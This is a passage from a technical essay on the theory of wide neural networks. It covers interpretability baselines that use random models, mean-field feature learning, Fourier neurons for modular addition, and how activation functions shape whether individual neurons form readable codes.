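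The directions themselves were very different in random and trained models. In random models, most responded to one or a few specific tokens. One direction in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which share only those letters. In the trained models, but not the random ones, directions in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these directions still had accurate descriptions. A direction that responds to one word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

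A random layer has such directions partly because it preserves structure already in the text. If the input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying it by a random matrix maps each of them to a new direction, so the output is still a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers add sparsity. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network turned unstructured Gaussian inputs into outputs nearly as sparse as those from structured inputs. Heap and colleagues don't determine which effect matters more in transformers.

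Other tests distinguish trained models from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025) compares Pythia-1B before and after training. Simple classifiers that read the residual stream without a sparse autoencoder identified properties such as a text's language or topic with 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. Since accuracy is high even without training, being able to read a feature from a layer is weak evidence that training put it there. Sparse autoencoders on the trained model were much better than those on the random model at isolating such properties in a few directions, but only slightly better on automated descriptions.

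The sparse autoencoder can itself fail to learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to their starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. The paper suggests that ordinary sparse autoencoders may train lazily, improving their reconstructions by slightly adjusting directions that stay close to random.

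Heap and colleagues found that description scores rose with size in random transformers as well as trained ones. They suspect this is because the larger models had larger dictionaries, whose directions were more specific. Scores in trained models must therefore rise faster than scores in random models of the same sizes to be evidence that larger models learn more interpretable features.

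## The feature-learning limit, where neurons follow a shared learned distribution

In the kernel limit, the hidden neurons still look random after training, so theorists know what they look like. In the feature-learning limit, every neuron changes during training, and how it changes depends on all the others. But in a network with one hidden layer, the neurons affect one another only through the network's output, so theorists can describe the whole layer by following one typical neuron instead of tracking infinitely many interacting ones.

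### The self-consistency loop

At c = 1, a network with one hidden layer outputs the average of aφ(w·x) over its neurons, where w is a neuron's list of incoming weights and a is its weight to the output.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, pointed out that the error of such a network depends on the neurons only through their distribution. Swapping two neurons changes nothing, and neither does replacing every neuron with two copies of itself. At infinite width, the distribution becomes a density ρ(a, w), which gives the share of neurons near each setting of the weights, and the output is

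f(x) = ∫ aφ(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw

Once the output is known, so is the movement of every neuron. Under gradient descent with squared error, a neuron with weights (a, w) moves downhill on the function

Ψ(a, w; ρ) = −(average over inputs x of [y(x) − f(x)] × aφ(w·x))

where y(x) is the target. In other words, each neuron changes so that its own contribution matches the remaining error better. The density then changes as

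∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

This is the equation for a fluid that flows downhill without gaining or losing material. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) derives it in this form. The density determines the output, the output determines the error, the error moves the neurons, and their movement changes the density. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), each neuron's path depends only on its own weights and the average distribution.

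If training includes weight decay and some random noise, the density eventually stops changing, and the loop becomes an equation to solve. For example, suppose each neuron has one weight w and contributes w² to the output, so that f is the average of w² over the layer. The target is 2, and the weights settle into the density

p(w) ∝ exp(−w²/2 + (2 − f)w²/3)

The first term comes from weight decay. The second makes large weights more likely as long as the output is below the target. This density is a bell curve around zero with variance 1/(1 − 2(2 − f)/3), and because f is the average of w², f has to equal that variance. If f were 1, the variance would be 3, which is too high. If f were 3, the variance would be 0.6, which is too low. Only f = 1.5 gives a variance equal to f, so we can tell without simulating individual neurons that the output is 1.5 and the weights follow a bell curve with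 variance 1.5.

### Independent, but only given the background

In the example, each weight is an independent draw from the same bell curve once f is fixed at 1.5. Neurons in this theory can still cooperate, because the independence holds only given the shared background, which all the neurons create together. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, in *Mean field sequence*, compare a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery. The bakery responds to the economy, which consists of businesses like it, but the economy hardly changes if this one bakery closes.

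The difference matters most when the loop has more than one solution. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study Bayesian networks, whose weights are drawn at random, with a preference for settings that fit the data. They note that the infinite-width limit of such a network is in general a mixture of self-consistent solutions, and that neurons are independent only within one of them. Suppose a network could sort fruit equally well by colour or by shape, and every trained network settles wholly on one or the other. Finding a neuron that responds to colour would then show which solution the network settled on, and so reveal a lot about the rest of the layer. Once we know that the network sorts by colour, examining one neuron tells us nothing more about the others.

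Vaintrob and Greenspan tested the loop directly. They trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a task with two input numbers, using unlimited data and a bounded activation function. Each hidden neuron has two incoming weights, so they could plot the layer as a cloud of points, which formed a clover leaf after training. They then froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons independently of one another, each from its own random start. A new neuron could learn the task only in combination with the frozen background.

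Together, the 2,048 neurons formed the same clover leaf. When Vaintrob and Greenspan combined them into a new network, its loss was very similar to the original's. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a background closer to the kernel limit, and the new neurons no longer matched the background. The match therefore depends on using the right background. However, they compared the clouds by eye, and the setting is the easiest for the theory, because a neuron with two inputs is simple to describe and there is only one layer to keep consistent.

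### The equations for deep networks

In a deep network, a neuron's inputs come from a layer that is also learning, and its effect on the output passes through later layers that are learning too. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, extended the loop to this case. They describe a neuron by h_μ(t), the total it receives on training example μ at time t. In the infinite-width limit, this total follows

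h_μ(t) = u_μ(t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ_α [A_μα(t, s) + Δ_α(s)Φ_μα(t, s)] g_α(s)

The terms are:

- u_μ(t) is what the neuron receives through its initial random weights. It is Gaussian, and its covariance is the activation kernel of the previous layer.
- Δ_α(s) is the network's error on example α at an earlier time s.
- Φ_μα(t, s) is the previous layer's activation kernel, comparing example μ at time t with example α at time s.
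- g_α(s) measures how strongly the neuron affected the output on example α at time s.
- A_μα(t, s) is a correction, needed because the same initial weights carry activations forward and errors backward.
- γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. At zero the whole integral disappears and the kernel limit returns, while at one the equation agrees with the limit that Yang and Hu found for muP.

The integral adds up everything the neuron has learned. If the network made an error on a photo of a cat, and this neuron could affect the output for that photo, the neuron's total also changes for every other photo that the previous layer represents similarly. A matching equation determines g, using information from the next layer. All neurons in a layer follow the same two equations and differ only in their random starting terms.

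The kernels must equal the averages over neurons that the equations produce. To find them, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, draw a sample of neurons, recompute the kernels from the sample and repeat until they stop changing. They compared the result to a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons each, trained on ten images from CIFAR-10. The theory correctly predicted the distribution of the neurons' totals both before and after training.

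In the feature-learning limit, the theorist knows the random initialization, the activation function and the kernels throughout training, which together determine the whole distribution of neurons. The activation kernel of a single trained layer is not enough to determine what the individual neurons do.

The size of the description grows with the number of training examples and time steps, but not with width. With P examples and T steps, each kernel has P²T² entries, which is a million for ten images and a hundred steps, and a trillion for a thousand images and a thousand steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that their method needs less memory than the network itself only if the width is much larger than P times T. They also derive the equations with P and T held fixed as the width grows, and warn that the theory may fail otherwise. Current language models train on trillions of tokens, so the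 full equations would save no memory for them. The equations help people interpret a network only if the task makes most of the kernel entries redundant.

### Neurons with jobs

Vaintrob and Hänni's version of the deep theory gives a reason to expect such redundancy. They describe a neuron by the list ζ of its totals on all possible inputs, and its density is

p(ζ) ∝ exp(−b·φ(ζ) − φ(ζ)·Γφ(ζ)) × (Gaussian density of ζ with covariance K)

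K is the previous layer's activation kernel. Without the exponential, the neuron would be random, as in the kernel limit. The vector b and the matrix Γ come from later layers and make response patterns that help reduce the loss more likely.

Most of this list stays random. Vaintrob and Hänni use the eigenvalues of K to split its directions into "active" ones, which carry what the network has learned, and "lazy" ones, which they can replace with fresh random noise while barely changing the output. With the bounded activation functions they assume, the eigenvalues of K add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger, whatever the width. How small the cutoff between active and lazy directions has to be depends on the task and on how accurately one wants to reproduce the network.

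In Vaintrob's informal picture, each neuron has a job from its layer's finite list, and the weight between two neurons is a random draw that depends only on their jobs. Suppose a network has to answer yes if an input has properties A and B, or properties C and D. The first hidden layer needs neurons for "A and B" and neurons for "C and D", and the second needs neurons that respond to either. If the first layer has 1,000 neurons, perhaps 500 have each job. If it has a million, 500,000 do. The number of weights between two layers of equal width grows from a million to a trillion, but the table of weight distributions for each pair of jobs stays the same.

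Vaintrob and Hänni use a precise version of this idea to prove that infinite width does not essentially change which tasks a network can learn from a reasonable amount of data. In the proof, they turn a small network into a wide one by replacing each neuron with many near-copies and rescaling the weights so that the output hardly changes. They also do the reverse, building a small network from a sample of the wide network's neurons.

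In the general theory, the number of jobs can grow with the number of training examples until the network has seen enough to learn the task, after which the task determines the number. A logic puzzle might require a handful of jobs, but nobody has counted how many predicting text would require. Labeling neurons by job is also a simplification, because the theory uses kernels and continuous densities, and a density need not divide into separate groups.

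### How a network adds on a clock

Theorists have carried this programme furthest on modular addition. Researchers first reverse-engineered a trained network to find its method. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, then took a network with one hidden layer, whose activation function squares its input, and wrote down weights that solve the task exactly.

To add n and m on a clock with P hours, each hidden neuron picks a frequency k. Its weights are waves, so on the pair (n, m) it receives cos α + cos β, where

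α = 2πkn/P + p₁ and β = 2πkm/P + p₂

The phases p₁ and p₂ differ from neuron to neuron. Squaring the sum produces a product of the two waves, and a school identity turns that product into a wave in n + m:

(cos α + cos β)² = cos²α + cos²β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β)

Only the cos(α + β) term is useful. The weight from this neuron to each possible answer q is cos(2πkq/P + p₁ + p₂), so averaging over many neurons with random phases cancels the other terms and leaves a wave proportional to cos(2πk(n + m − q)/P) for each frequency. This wave peaks when q is the right answer.

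On a 12-hour clock, the right answer to 7 + 8 is 3. Frequency 1 gives a score of 1 to the answer 3 and 0.87 to its neighbours, 2 and 4. Frequency 5 also gives 1 to the answer 3, but −0.87 to 2 and 4, so the neighbours' scores cancel when the two frequencies are added. With all frequencies from 1 to 11, the right answer scores 11 and every other answer scores −1.

The neurons add the numbers collectively. Each one contributes a useful wave and three kinds of unwanted terms, which cancel only when averaged across neurons. A neuron's job is a frequency and a pair of phases, and the size of the clock determines how many frequencies exist. Widening the layer adds more neurons with the same jobs, so the unwanted terms cancel more completely.

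Networks trained by gradient descent learn a similar method, which *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes as a majority vote among neurons with aligned phases. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the winner depends on each frequency's initial strength and phase misalignment.

### Deriving the Fourier neurons

Small networks often "grok" this task: they fit their training sums early, keep failing on new ones for a long time and then improve suddenly. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived both the Fourier neurons and a sudden change of this kind from the self-consistency loop. They train with noise and weight decay until the weights reach equilibrium. For a network with one output, the density of a neuron's incoming weights is

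p(w) ∝ exp(−|w|²/(2v) + (s²/2) [Σ t(x)φ(w·x)]²), with t(x) = (y(x) − f(x))/σ²

The sum runs over the training examples, v and s² are the variances that the incoming and output weights would have without data, and σ² is the noise level. The first term keeps weights small. The second favours neurons whose responses match the remaining error. It contains a square because output weights can be negative, so a neuron whose responses are the exact opposite of the error is equally useful. The average output f comes from kernel regression, as in the kernel limit but with a noise term added. The kernel is now an average over the learned density p, so f and p depend on each other.

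For modular addition, symmetry makes the loop solvable. Adding 1 to both the first number and the answer turns every correct sum into another correct sum. Waves are the patterns that such a shift changes only by a constant factor, so the equations separate into one problem for each frequency. Multiplying both numbers and the answer by the same nonzero number also keeps sums correct. When P is prime, this can turn any frequency into any other, so the problem is the same for every frequency. The network's whole error then reduces to one number, r, the fraction of the target it still misses.

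Let Φ be the strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights, assumed equal for the two numbers being added. Its density is proportional to e^(−P × cost), where

cost(Φ) = Φ − gΦ² + cΦ³

The first term is ordinary weight decay, the middle term is the benefit of reducing the error, with g proportional to r²/σ⁴, and the last is an extra penalty on large weights. With P = 401, and c = 1 for illustration, the expression has a second low point near Φ = 0.9 at g = 1.9, but a neuron is about e³⁶ times less likely to be there than at zero. At g = 2.1, a neuron is about e⁴⁴ times more likely to be at the second low point than at zero. Increasing g by about 10% therefore takes the neurons from almost certainly lacking the frequency to almost certainly having it.

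In the full loop, the change is less abrupt. Once some neurons learn the frequency, the error r falls, which lowers g, so the remaining neurons are no longer pushed to learn it. As the noise level falls through a certain range, a growing share of neurons has the frequency while the others stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare this with water vapour condensing, where droplets form, the pressure drops, and liquid and vapour coexist until the volume has shrunk further. In their numerical solution for P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, this mixed stage runs from a noise level of about 0.227 down to about 0.175, and the network's error falls by 30% over that range. The resulting weights match the waves in Gromov's solution, including the free choice of phases.

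Vaintrob and Greenspan call this a complete explanation, in a statistical sense, of what each neuron does, and say that it would have revealed the trigonometric method even if nobody had reverse-engineered it. The derivation goes well beyond reverse engineering, but it relies on several simplifications. Rubin and colleagues lower the noise, which has a similar effect to adding data, and examine the equilibrium at each noise level, so they do not model sudden changes in the network during training. They also train on every possible sum, which makes the symmetry exact but leaves no new sums to show when the network shifts from memorizing to generalizing. Finally, they chose the extra weight penalty so that the frequencies would separate, though an approximate calculation with a more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results.

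*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) explains grokking as a move during training from the kernel regime to the feature-learning regime. But showing that waves solve the task doesn't prove that gradient descent must find them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this point and notes that earlier analysis of the training dynamics assumed from the start that waves were the right patterns to look for.

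Rubin and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks more directly on another task. The target depended on a single direction in a 150-dimensional input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. They trained 200 networks and measured how strongly each neuron's weights pointed in that direction. Before the transition, the weights formed one bump around zero, and after it, additional bumps appeared near +1 and −1. The theory predicted the shape of the distribution well, and the match improved as the networks were scaled up. The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, where a fixed kernel would need about 500,000, because learning the easy linear part had already identified the relevant direction.

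### An easier population and less important neurons

In the feature-learning limit, a layer becomes easier to describe as a whole as it gets wider, but each neuron matters less. Each neuron in a layer of N contributes about 1/N of the output, so deleting one changes the output by around 1% in a layer of 100 and around 0.01% in a layer of 10,000. Researchers who look for mechanisms by switching off neurons one at a time should expect to see smaller effects in wider layers, even if the mechanism is the same. To detect it, they would have to switch off all the neurons that serve the same function together.

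However, a researcher would not need to examine every neuron in the layer. If 30% of neurons respond to cats, a random sample of 1,000 will typically give an estimate between 28.5% and 31.5%, whether the layer has ten thousand neurons or ten million. Sampling is less reliable for finding rare jobs. If one neuron in a thousand does a particular job, a sample of 1,000 will include none of them more than a third of the time.

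The description should also carry over between training runs. Two networks trained from different random starts draw their neurons from the same distribution, provided they reach the same solution of the loop. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* uses this to show that two wide networks with one hidden layer can have their weights blended without a large rise in loss, once the neurons of one are reordered to match the other's. So of the three meanings of "interpretable", the feature-learning limit gives the most support to short, recurring mechanisms.

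However, a mechanism can be compact and recurring without being readable by humans. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that develops mathematical explanations of neural networks, believes that the structure of most networks will be far too complex for a human to understand fully, even if a mathematical explanation of it exists and is useful for prediction. As an example of such prediction, the Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a network that answers yes only if three independent conditions hold. Anyone who knows this can calculate how often the network answers yes much more efficiently than by running it on many inputs.

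The mean-field equations don't guarantee a readable solution. The solution for modular addition is readable because Rubin and colleagues knew the task's symmetries in advance and used them to reduce the equations to one unknown number. Nobody has a comparable list of symmetries for English text, so solving the equations there could produce an accurate table of kernels that is no easier to read than the weights. Researchers still get more guidance from these equations than from the kernel limit, because they know to look for a few active directions and groups of neurons that share them.

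Learning features also doesn't guarantee that the neurons form groups. In both of Rubin and colleagues' tasks, the neurons still follow a single bell curve during a stage before the transition. In general, such a bell curve can stretch along the directions that matter for the task, much as the weights in the w² example spread from a variance of 1 to 1.5. The activation kernel then shows that the layer has learned, but a researcher who examined the neurons one by one would find only random mixtures. Whether individual neurons are readable depends on whether the learned distribution splits into separate clusters and whether each cluster stands for one thing.

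## How the learned code is divided among neurons

The activation function strongly affects whether the neurons of a feature-learning layer form readable clusters. In some networks, a few neurons account for nearly all of the learned code, however wide the layer is.

### One kernel, many codes

Suppose a layer of 500 neurons separates photos of cats from photos of cars. In one version, half of the neurons have activation 1 on every cat and 0 on every car, and the other half do the reverse. The kernel entry is 250/500 = 0.5 for two photos of the same subject and 0 for a cat and a car. In another version, one neuron has activation √250 ≈ 15.8 on cats only, another has the same activation on cars only, and the other 498 are always at zero. The kernel entries are again 250/500 = 0.5 and 0. The two layers have the same kernel, although the first uses 250 neurons per subject and the second uses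 one.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, use a similar pair of examples to argue that a theory of kernels cannot explain how a layer represents what it has learned. They call the set of classes that activate a neuron its code, and the collection of codes in a layer that layer's coding scheme.

The same problem applies to neural collapse, a well-known observation about trained classifiers. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all training images of one class become nearly identical, and the class averages end up equally far apart. This is not evidence that individual neurons are readable, because rotating the activations preserves these distances but can turn a layer with one neuron per class into one where every neuron responds to every class.

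### A theory of wide classifiers

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory covers fully connected classifiers with an output multiplier of 1/N, as in the feature-learning limit. It describes the Bayesian posterior, in which the probability of a set of weights is

p(weights) ∝ exp(−loss/T) × (Gaussian density of the weights)

When the noise level T is close to zero, nearly all the probability lies on networks that fit the training data. The Gaussian density, which acts as weight decay, determines which of these networks are most likely. Long training with weight decay and added noise samples from this distribution.

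The width N, the number of training examples P and the number of input dimensions all grow in proportion. This is closer to practice than letting only the width grow, although the numbers of classes and layers stay fixed. The penalty on the output weights must also get stronger as P grows. Otherwise, larger datasets would produce larger output weights, which would partly cancel the 1/N multiplier, and the hidden layers would learn less.

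In the main toy task, a network with 500 hidden neurons learns to classify 500 inputs that are at right angles to one another and have random class labels. Inputs in the same class share only their label, so any similarity in how the hidden layer represents them must be learned. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled networks with three activation functions on a two-class version of this task. The kernels looked similar, but the neurons had three different coding schemes.

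### Linear neurons: an analog code

A linear neuron passes on its total unchanged. In a linear network, the output weights follow a bell curve, and each neuron's response is proportional to its output weight, apart from random variation. If the labels are y = +1 and y = −1, a neuron with output weight a has an average activation of

ay/u

where u is the variance of the output weights. Its contribution to the output is a times this activation, or a²y/u. The average of a² over the layer is u, so the network's output is y, the correct answer.

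The network gets the right answer without any neuron having a distinct role. All neurons respond to all classes but with different strengths, which van Meegen and Sompolinsky call an analog code. This fits the symmetry of a linear layer. Rotating the layer's activations and adjusting the weights to match changes neither the output nor the weight penalty, so there is no reason for the code to align with individual neurons.

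The linear case also shows that a strong learned representation may not improve predictions much. There, the average prediction is the same as in the lazy limit, and feature learning only reduces the variation between sampled networks.

### Sigmoidal neurons: a redundant code

The activation of a sigmoidal neuron rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its total increases. In the last hidden layer of a sigmoidal network, the density of a neuron's output weights has the form

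p(a) ∝ exp(−P × cost(a))

With P = 500, a setting whose cost is 0.02 higher is about 22,000 times less likely, so the neurons gather at the lowest points of the cost function. Several low points have almost exactly the same cost, and each corresponds to a code. The self-consistency loop keeps their costs nearly equal. If one code had a much lower cost than the others, nearly every neuron would have that code, and the remaining errors would lower the cost of the other codes.

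In a version of the toy task with three classes, half of the inputs are in class A and a quarter each in B and C. Most neurons were active on A and B, on A and C, or on B and C, and a small fraction were active on all three. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this a redundant code, because large groups of neurons share each pattern. Such neurons are fairly readable even though none is dedicated to a single class. For example, a neuron active on A and B detects "not C".

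However, the coding scheme depends on the target values used in training, even when the classes stay the same. The network has one output per class, which it learns to set to 1 for the right class and to a lower number for the wrong ones. When the lower number was 0.1, there were neurons for every single class and every pair of classes. At 0.3, the neurons for B alone and C alone had disappeared, and at 0.4, those for A alone had too, leaving no single-class neurons. The neurons active on all three classes appeared at 0.5.

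The layer also uses more codes than it needs. The theory has other self-consistent solutions with only three codes, but they become exponentially less likely as width increases.

### ReLU neurons: a sparse code

In ReLU networks, three neurons, one for each class, do almost all of the classification on the three-class task. Their activations and output weights are both about √N, so each contributes about √N × √N/N = 1 to the output. The other 497 neurons all have the same output weights, and their responses to the inputs reveal little about the class. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this a sparse code.

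Weight decay helps explain why a few ReLU neurons can replace many. Suppose M identical neurons each have activation s and output weight b. Together they add Mbs to the network's sum. In suitable units, the penalty on their incoming and output weights is M(b² + s²). A single ReLU neuron with activation √M·s and output weight √M·b adds the same amount and has the same penalty.

A sigmoidal neuron cannot do this, because its activation never exceeds 1. To replace 100 fully active neurons, it would need an output weight 100 times as large. The penalty on that weight would be 10,000b², compared with 100b² for the 100 neurons together.

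For ReLU neurons, the penalty is the same for many weak neurons as for one strong one. Noise may break this tie in favor of a few strong neurons. A neuron without a role can take many different weight settings, so more of the possible networks have a few strong neurons and many idle ones than have many weak neurons.

### Tests on images

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also trained networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer on 100 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. The same three kinds of code appeared. The ReLU network had three strong neurons, one per digit, while neurons in the sigmoidal network responded to one or two digits. The codes mostly carried over to new images.

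This was not the case for CIFAR-10, a dataset of photos of animals and vehicles. A sigmoidal network trained on 100 photos from three classes had a clear redundant code on those photos, but not on new ones, where its predictions were almost random. A larger network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, was trained on 50,000 photos from all ten classes. It reached 45% accuracy on new photos, and its code only partly carried over to them.

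Neurons can therefore look readable on the training data without representing anything useful about the world. The toy task is an extreme example because its class labels are random, so the neurons can only reflect memorized answers. Researchers who interpret neurons need to check their interpretations on data the network has not seen.

### Neurons with fixed roles

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output, so any network in which neuron 17 detects the digit 0 has an equally good counterpart in which neuron 18 does. Across all the networks that fit the data, every neuron in the layer has the same distribution of roles. A researcher can use a label such as "neuron 17 detects 0" only if the neuron keeps that role within one particular network.

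Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested this by continuing to sample after the networks had fitted their data, which kept changing the weights. In linear networks, each neuron's output weights took values from across the whole bell curve over time, so a neuron that responded strongly to a class could later respond weakly or with the opposite sign. Neurons kept their codes in the last hidden layer of sigmoidal networks and in every hidden layer of the ReLU networks, because to trade roles they would have to pass through extremely unlikely weight settings.

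The training rule treats all neurons alike, but each network ends up with one particular assignment of roles. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. A magnet is a familiar example, since it points in one direction even though the laws of magnetism don't favour any.

A layer can also have a clear coding scheme even if its neurons have no fixed roles. In sigmoidal networks with two hidden layers, the neurons of the first layer switched codes during sampling, but reordering the neurons made the layer look the same as before. A description of the layer's codes would remain accurate, even though a list of what each neuron does would soon be out of date.

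### What extra width adds

In this theory, widening a layer has a different effect for each activation function. The table shows what happens when a layer becomes 100 times as wide, with the amount of data growing in proportion.

| Activation function | Coding scheme | Effect of 100 times more neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Every neuron responds to every class | 100 times as many mixed neurons |
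| Sigmoidal | Large groups of neurons share each code | About 100 times as many copies of each code |
| ReLU | One strong neuron per class | Mostly idle neurons, with the strong neurons' activations about 10 times as large |

In the ReLU case, three neurons carry the classes whether the layer has 500 neurons or 50,000, so widening it lowers their share from 0.6% to 0.006%. A random sample of 1,000 neurons from the wider layer would include at least one of the three only about 6% of the time. By this measure, the wider network is much harder to interpret.

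But its mechanism is no more complicated, and the important neurons are easy to find because their activations are large. Switching off any one of them would also have a large effect, unlike in an ordinary mean-field layer. A low share of readable neurons can therefore mean either that the layer is hard to understand or that most of it is idle.

### When a few neurons carry a feature

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) gives a rough method for predicting how many neurons will specialize in a feature. They call a neuron specialized if its response to the feature has a definite nonzero value instead of varying randomly around zero. The neurons in the bumps near +1 and −1 in the earlier experiment with a 150-dimensional input are an example.

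The method compares several ways a random network could solve the task by chance and picks the most likely one. It ignores constant factors, so it predicts how quantities grow rather than their exact values. In one example, the target is a cubic function of one direction in the d-dimensional input. The network has one hidden layer with a bounded activation function and uses the output scaling of the lazy limit.

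Specializing costs about d per neuron, because a random neuron's weights are spread over d directions and it is very unlikely that they all line up with the right one. If M neurons specialize, they also need unusually large output weights to produce the target, at a total cost of about N/M. The whole cost is

cost ≈ dM + N/M

This quantity is lowest when M ≈ √(N/d). With 100 input dimensions and 10,000 neurons, about ten neurons should specialize, giving a value of around 2,000. Leaving every neuron random would give about d³, or a million. Strengthening the feature slightly in every neuron, which widens the bell curve of weights without splitting it, would give about 30,000. The number of training examples needed to learn the task grows in proportion to the lowest of these values.

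If the layer becomes 100 times as wide, the predicted number of specialized neurons rises only tenfold, so their share falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. When Rubin and colleagues widened a network while keeping the input dimension and the dataset fixed, the number of specialized neurons did grow in proportion to √N.

With the 1/N output multiplier of the feature-learning limit, the second term in the cost becomes N²/M, and the best number of specialized neurons is about N/√d. With 100 input dimensions, that is about a tenth of the layer at any width. So the choice of parameterization affects both whether a layer learns and whether the neurons that carry a feature remain a fixed share of the layer or become rarer as the layer widens.

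Rubin and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to compute the parity of two bits. For ReLU neurons, the estimate favors neither many specialized neurons nor a single one with a larger response. In the experiments, only a few neurons specialized, and their responses grew with width at roughly the predicted rate of (N/d)^(1/4). This agrees with the sparse code that van Meegen and Sompolinsky found, though the two studies used different output scalings and loss functions.

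Widening a layer can move a feature to another layer. In networks with two hidden layers, neurons in the first layer specialized in a feature when that layer was narrow. As Rubin and colleagues widened it, neurons in the second layer began to specialize in the feature instead, and the first layer became nearly random. A researcher who looked only at the first layer might wrongly conclude that the wider network had stopped representing the feature in readable neurons.

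### Why specialists break the mean-field average

Mean-field theory assumes that each neuron is a negligible part of a large population. If a layer of N neurons needs three specialists, their share is 3/N, which approaches zero as N grows. The infinite-width density of a typical neuron therefore describes only the idle neurons and omits the three that account for what the network does.

Drawing neurons independently from a finite-width density doesn't solve the problem. If each neuron became a specialist with probability 3/N, about 5% of networks would have no specialists and would fail at the task. The number of specialists varies much less in a trained network, because neurons stop learning a feature once enough others encode it, as in modular addition. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory of ReLU networks therefore treats the strong neurons individually and applies mean-field averaging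 only to the rest.

### What bounded activations rule out

Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem on what infinitely wide networks can learn assumes that activations stay between −1 and 1. They use this assumption to build a small network from a random sample of a wide network's neurons, which would not work if the sample could miss one indispensable neuron.

A short calculation shows why bounded activations prevent this. In their setup, the output weights have variance 1 before training, and the output is an average over N neurons. If M neurons with activations of at most 1 are to contribute 1 to the output, their output weights must average at least N/M. The probability of such large weights is roughly

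exp(−M × (N/M)²/2) = exp(−N²/(2M))

Vaintrob and Hänni measure a task's difficulty by a number s, defined so that a random network of width N solves the task with probability of about exp(−sN). A solution much less likely than this would almost never occur among the sampled networks. N²/(2M) therefore cannot be much larger than sN, so M must be at least about N/(2s). If s is 5, at least about a tenth of the layer's neurons must contribute to the solution.

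A neuron with an unbounded activation function, such as ReLU, can avoid this limit. If its activation and output weight are both √N, a single ReLU neuron contributes 1 to the output. The probability of such a neuron falls only exponentially with N, so it can be part of a typical solution at any width.

Most current language models use activation functions with no upper limit, such as GELU and SwiGLU. One could cap the activations of a trained network at a high enough value without changing its outputs on a given set of inputs, so assuming a cap may matter little for what networks can learn, but it matters a lot for how the code is divided among neurons. By the same calculation, raising the cap from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum number of neurons by a factor of 100, and a cap near √N removes the minimum.

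The theorem gives no reason to expect many copies of each role in models with unbounded activations. A good description of a wide layer might need a distribution for most of the neurons and a separate list of exceptional ones. The √(N/d) specialists in the cubic task show that bounded activations don't guarantee many copies either if the output scales as in the lazy limit.

### Sampling and ordinary training

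Most of these results are about networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior, and ordinary training might find different networks. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that training algorithms reach the posterior. Rubin and colleagues approximated it by training their networks with noise, which they note can take a long time.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also trained networks of 100 neurons on 100 inputs using gradient descent without noise. The sigmoidal networks reached the same redundant code as before, apart from a few neurons in some runs. The ReLU networks also developed a code, but from every random start they tried, it was less sparse than with noise. They suspect that networks without noise get stuck in local minima. The redundant code can therefore form without sampling, but having a single ReLU neuron per class may depend on it.

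Results from gradient-trained networks in neuroscience also support the broader claim that the activation function shapes the code. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* studies networks that learn to sort inputs into two categories. The activation function and the network's initial connections both affect how selectively neurons respond to a category.

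Weight decay may matter more than noise for whether ordinary networks have such clear codes. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's runs, with or without noise, a code began to appear while the loss was still falling, and weight decay sharpened it afterwards. They think the dataset-dependent penalty on the output weights is crucial, and that others had not seen these codes because practitioners don't normally use such a penalty. This theory alone is therefore not enough reason to expect one clean neuron per class in a wide ReLU network trained in the usual way.

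## How closely finite networks follow the limit

The neuron distributions and coding schemes described so far come from theories of very wide layers. Real layers have thousands or tens of thousands of neurons and usually train on far more examples than that. Whether the theories apply to them depends on how wide a layer has to be before it behaves like an infinitely wide one.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

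The Discretization Hypothesis is that a finite network approximates an infinite one, as a weather model's grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. A wider or deeper network would perform better because its approximation error is smaller, just as a finer grid gives a more accurate forecast.

On this view, a network's finite size saves data, time, memory and computation but typically makes the network worse. Simon and colleagues say that the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. One task on which narrow networks do better would not disprove it, since a wide network might get the same advantage from something else, such as stronger weight decay.

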